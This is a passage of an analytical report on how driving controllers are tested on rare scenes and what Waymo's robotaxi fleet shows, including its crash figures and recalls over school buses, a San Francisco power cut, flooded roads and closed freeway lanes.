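A controller that improves after training on rare scenes may have learned to handle unexpected situations, or only what particular scenes look like, such as work zones in Pittsburgh. Most of the evidence can't fully separate these two explanations, but it suggests that similarity between the training and test scenes matters a lot.

When Liu and colleagues added Waymo's rare scenes to NVIDIA's, scores rose slightly for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones but fell from 0.747 to 0.699 at complex intersections. They attribute the fall to differences between the sources. NVIDIA's data had 671 examples of cones or closures that override the lane markings, while Waymo's had 52. NVIDIA's also had 62 examples of people directing traffic, and Waymo's had none. The explanation is plausible, but eight intersections are too few to establish it.

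In Xu and colleagues' own test, training on Waymo's rare scenes raised a simple baseline's rater feedback score slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22. Two changes unrelated to rare training data each helped about as much. Adding more cameras gave another 0.08, and sampling several paths for each scene gave 0.09.

When Huang and colleagues limited work zones to 20% of their training clips, the score on the unchanged test set fell from 73.1 to 68.1. They note that the limit also reduced the total amount of training data, so either change could have caused the drop. Replacing the removed work-zone clips with other clips would have kept the total constant.

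Two results are harder to explain by familiarity alone. When Ghosh and colleagues trained PlanTF on work zones from a single city, its score improved on the test set from all 17 cities, so it had learned something that carried over to new streets. It had mainly learned to keep moving, though, and it left the permitted area more often until it was trained on more cities. Adding the reasoning labels to the same clips raised nuVLA's score by 8 points, so that gain can't come from seeing more scenes. But the test clips still came from the same company's search, and nuVLA may partly have learned from the labels what that search tends to select.

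A stricter experiment would leave an entire kind of condition out of training. For example, a team could train a controller on work zones, animals and emergency vehicles, then test it on floods. If the controller also improved on floods, it would have learned something that applies beyond its training scenes.

### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate per mile

Suppose a controller fails once in every 10 miles of the driving that Waymo's search selects. If that driving makes up 0.03% of all miles, those failures occur about once every 33,000 miles overall. This is the exposure formula again, and a benchmark provides very little of the data required to use it.

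A rater feedback score of 7.9 can't be converted into a failure rate, because it doesn't record whether the car would have crashed. Even a closed-loop collision rate applies only to the benchmark's mixture of scenes, which needn't match the mixture on the road. For example, work zones make up a large share of Motional's clips, partly because they are common in its logs and partly because they take many forms. The score also leaves out the 99.97% of driving outside these rare scenarios. If the same controller failed once in 10,000 ordinary miles, more than three quarters of its failures would happen in ordinary driving.

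HiDrive and interPlan don't show how often each type of scene occurs in real driving, because their designers chose how many of each to include. A failure rate over these scenes therefore depends on the designers' choices, as it does for adversarially generated scenarios.

Selection can also make a benchmark too easy. Ghosh and colleagues dropped work-zone scenes in which a replay of the human driver scored poorly, mainly to remove faulty reconstructions. But the simulator deducts points for hard braking, near misses and crossing into an oncoming lane, even where cones leave no other legal path. The filter removed nearly half of the 4,244 scenes, probably including some of the most dangerous ones. The original videos were also filmed by day in good weather, so the results don't show how these planners would handle a work zone at night or in the rain.

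## What have robotaxi fleets shown about rare conditions?

A working fleet, unlike a benchmark, meets each condition only as often as it occurs on the road, so rare conditions hardly affect the fleet's overall results. According to Waymo's own analysis, its robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Yet between September 2025 and May 2026, they drove past stopped school buses, stalled during a power cut, entered floodwater and drove into closed freeway lanes.

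### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published figures imply these counts:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
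|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

(The intervals treat the human rates as exact and the crashes as independent.)

Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of the work. The crash counts come from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo publishes the data behind its charts, and peer-reviewed journals have published its method. Even a fairly large error in the benchmark would not reverse the result. The human injury rate includes a correction for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would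 still be 74%.

The figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles without one. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, and Waymo's true rate could still be up to 1.6 times theirs under the clean-record bound.

There is even less evidence about particular conditions. Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. None of its five areas gets much snow, and the human benchmarks exclude freeways. The breakdown by crash type doesn't help, because it sorts crashes by outcome, not condition.

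Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its totals don't show how much its software contributed. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of individual crash reports by the independent newsletter Understanding AI, includes several crashes in which the software's contribution is unclear. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and changed lanes when a dog ran into the road, and another vehicle hit it from behind. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school at drop-off time. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 mph, faster than a human could have. But the car may have been going too fast for the circumstances before it braked.

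A bigger limitation is that the comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo vehicle, so it leaves out cases where the vehicle broke the law without hitting anything.

### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to stay stopped, but Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too soon. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. The cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a stopped Waymo car as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing.

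The feature had been there before without causing this behaviour. A release can evidently raise the failure rate in a slice its developers weren't trying to change, so each new release needs testing even on slices that the previous version passed.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first failure it knows of came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* gives the same date for an incident in Atlanta in which, according to NHTSA, a car came out of a side street, passed close to children getting off a school bus, and turned left around the front of it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing media reports. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it between 5 and 17 November, before filing a recall of 3,067 vehicles on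 10 December.

The number of failures depends on the definition. Waymo's recall report lists 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. According to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six. In one of the Austin cases, the car moved off while a student was crossing the street. Waymo reports no collisions, so none of these failures appear in its crash record.

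### Did the school-bus fix work?

The Austin district did not think the software updates had solved the problem. Its lawyer wrote that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo reassured the district about the updates in a letter of 5 November. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fix didn't reach every car until 17 November. We would need to know which software version each car was running to interpret the five violations.

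The district also asked Waymo to stop operating during student pickup and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused to suspend service during those times because it believed the fix was sufficient.

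The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of a failure on 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On a clear, dry morning in Austin, an empty Waymo met an oncoming school bus and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

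The recall had dealt with a car that moved off to avoid being in the way, but this car moved off because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Even a thorough test of the driving software alone would have missed this failure, so a slice test has to include the remote staff if the car can ask them for help.

These records are not enough to calculate how Waymo's rate of passing stopped school buses compares with other drivers'. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which makes Waymo look less unusual, but the bus's stop-arm cameras photograph only vehicles that fail to stop, so the number of drivers who waited is unknown. Waymo's recall report also doesn't include how many stopped school buses its cars had met.

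NHTSA returned to the question in November 2026 with a *recall query* (an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate) covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's filing, quotes the agency as finding that "a majority" of the incidents happened after 17 November 2025, and the Reuters story reports the same. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed and is still looking for the causes of the later incidents.

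Most of the incidents could have happened after the fix even if it greatly reduced their rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and about 35 school weeks followed before the query opened. If NHTSA had counted 100 incidents, 40 in the first period and 60 in the second, the weekly number would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.7, or by about 60%. Outsiders can't do the real calculation because the total is confidential. Even so, cars that pass stopped school buses for months after a recall still have a problem with that condition, whether or not it is the problem the recall described.

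Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation and issue a ticket, and the first known failure didn't lead to one. Schools also close for the summer, which removes much of the exposure.

A proper check would count encounters with stopped school buses. If the cars had been passing 2% of them, the clean-record bound would require 150 encounters without a failure to show that the new rate was lower, and 1,500 to show that it was below 0.2%. Even if only one car in ten met such a bus each week, a fleet of 3,067 would reach 1,500 encounters in five weeks. The gradual installation in November also allowed a good comparison, because cars with the old and new software were driving at the same time for 12 days. Waymo may well have made these checks, but its recall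 report mentions "successful validation" without giving any results. In ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas*, Ahmed Banafa of San Jose State University raises what seems the right question, whether the company would let a third party check the fix.

### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a fire cut power to much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at the dark traffic lights and blocked streets. According to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises*, people had to retrieve at least 63 of them, one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes, and Waymo suspended its service. Head Topics is a news aggregator, and it misreports the question put to the remote assistant in Austin, so its numbers need some caution. The event itself is not in doubt, and Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous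 fleet after incident flags major safety issue* includes a Reuters photograph of a Waymo halted in the road on 20 December.

The stalled cars in San Francisco caused trouble because so many stalled together. A tester who considers one car at a time would see each stall as a mild failure. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each stalls on one day in 1,000. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls per day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in 10 million. Now suppose the cars stall only when the whole city loses power, which happens on one day in 1,000. Each car's failure rate is the same and the average is still one stall per day, but all 1,000 cars stall at once.

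Remote assistance can make a power cut harder for a fleet to handle. If every car asks a person for help at a dark traffic signal, as the car in Austin did at the school bus, a power cut produces hundreds of requests within minutes and the cars have to wait for a response. To find this problem in advance, developers have to simulate the whole fleet and its remote staff.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its system detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the defect may cause a car on higher-speed roads to slow for such water but not stop. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

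The car had detected the hazard, so it would have passed a test of perception alone. Only a closed-loop test, or at least a test of the chosen action, would have exposed the failure.

Unlike the school-bus defect, this one doesn't seem to have come from a particular release. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, which suggests that earlier versions had the same problem. Head Topics reports that the incident happened in San Antonio, which isn't among the five areas in Waymo's crash comparison. When a company expands to a place with more flash floods, an existing weakness has more chances to cause incidents.

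Waymo first responded, on the same day, by restricting where its cars could go in certain weather and changing their maps to keep them away from such roads. In May it was still developing a final remedy. In the failure-rate formula, the restrictions lower the slice's exposure but not its failure rate. Suppose a car would drive into 20% of the flooded fast roads it meets, and the restrictions keep it away from 95% of those it would otherwise meet. Floods then contribute a twentieth as much to the overall failure rate, but the car would still drive into 20% of the flooded roads it does meet. These might include the least predictable floods, such as one from a burst water main on a dry day.

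Restricting service with weather rules and maps is a sensible emergency measure, and much quicker than developing new software. It needs a different test, though, in which the tester takes a record of past floods and works out what share the rules and maps would have excluded.

### Closed freeway lanes

Freeways brought another set of conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, gives this sequence:

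| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | In Phoenix, one car passes a ramp closure sign and enters a planned construction zone |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has introduced measures to improve awareness of closures |
| 18 May | In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
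| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software, and starts to resume freeway driving on 25 June |

The measures taken after the Phoenix incidents didn't prevent the Bay Area incidents, although both involved closed freeways. In Phoenix the cars missed signs at a ramp, and in the Bay Area they drove between cones that marked off the next lane. A tester who checked the first measures only against ramp closures could have found no failures and still missed the problem with cones. Testing a fix against the broader condition, here every common way of closing a freeway, is better than replaying the incidents that prompted it.

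Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two dates. If the cars on each date met the same closure, the 13 entries are closer to three independent observations. The clustering also suggests failure regimes, since a mistake that several cars make within a day is unlikely to be isolated.

Waymo says that in the Bay Area incidents the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. These causes need separate tests. A tester can check whether the system detects the zone, but testing the second cause requires adding another hazard, such as a slow truck, to see whether the car swerves into the closed lane to avoid it. The remedy addresses both causes and also makes the car slow down when it may be in a construction zone, which should help even when recognition is uncertain. The recall report contains no test results for any of these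 changes.

### Was training to blame?

The public evidence doesn't show whether neglecting rare conditions in training caused any of these failures. Waymo's cars also don't rely only on learned controllers. The recall reports mention designed features, maps, weather rules and remote staff, any of which can determine what a car does.

Rarity alone is a poor explanation for the school-bus failures. School buses were presumably no rarer in August 2025 than in July, but the behaviour appeared only with the August release. The fault could have come from retraining the prediction software or from a change that an engineer wrote by hand, and Waymo doesn't specify which.

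The flood case looks more like neglect, since the car detected the water but responded too weakly. Training with too few floods or too small a penalty could produce that response, but so could a hand-written rule with a badly chosen threshold, which would have nothing to do with training. In the freeway cases, a failure to recognise cones may come from a lack of examples. Better recognition might not have been enough, though, because the planners that Ghosh and colleagues tested in work zones did badly even with a full description of the scene.

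Waymo could settle the matter for the learned parts of its system by running the retraining test for neglect. For an outsider, the most useful figures would be simple counts of the stopped school buses, dark traffic signals, flooded roads and closed lanes the cars met before and after each fix, and of how many times the cars failed.
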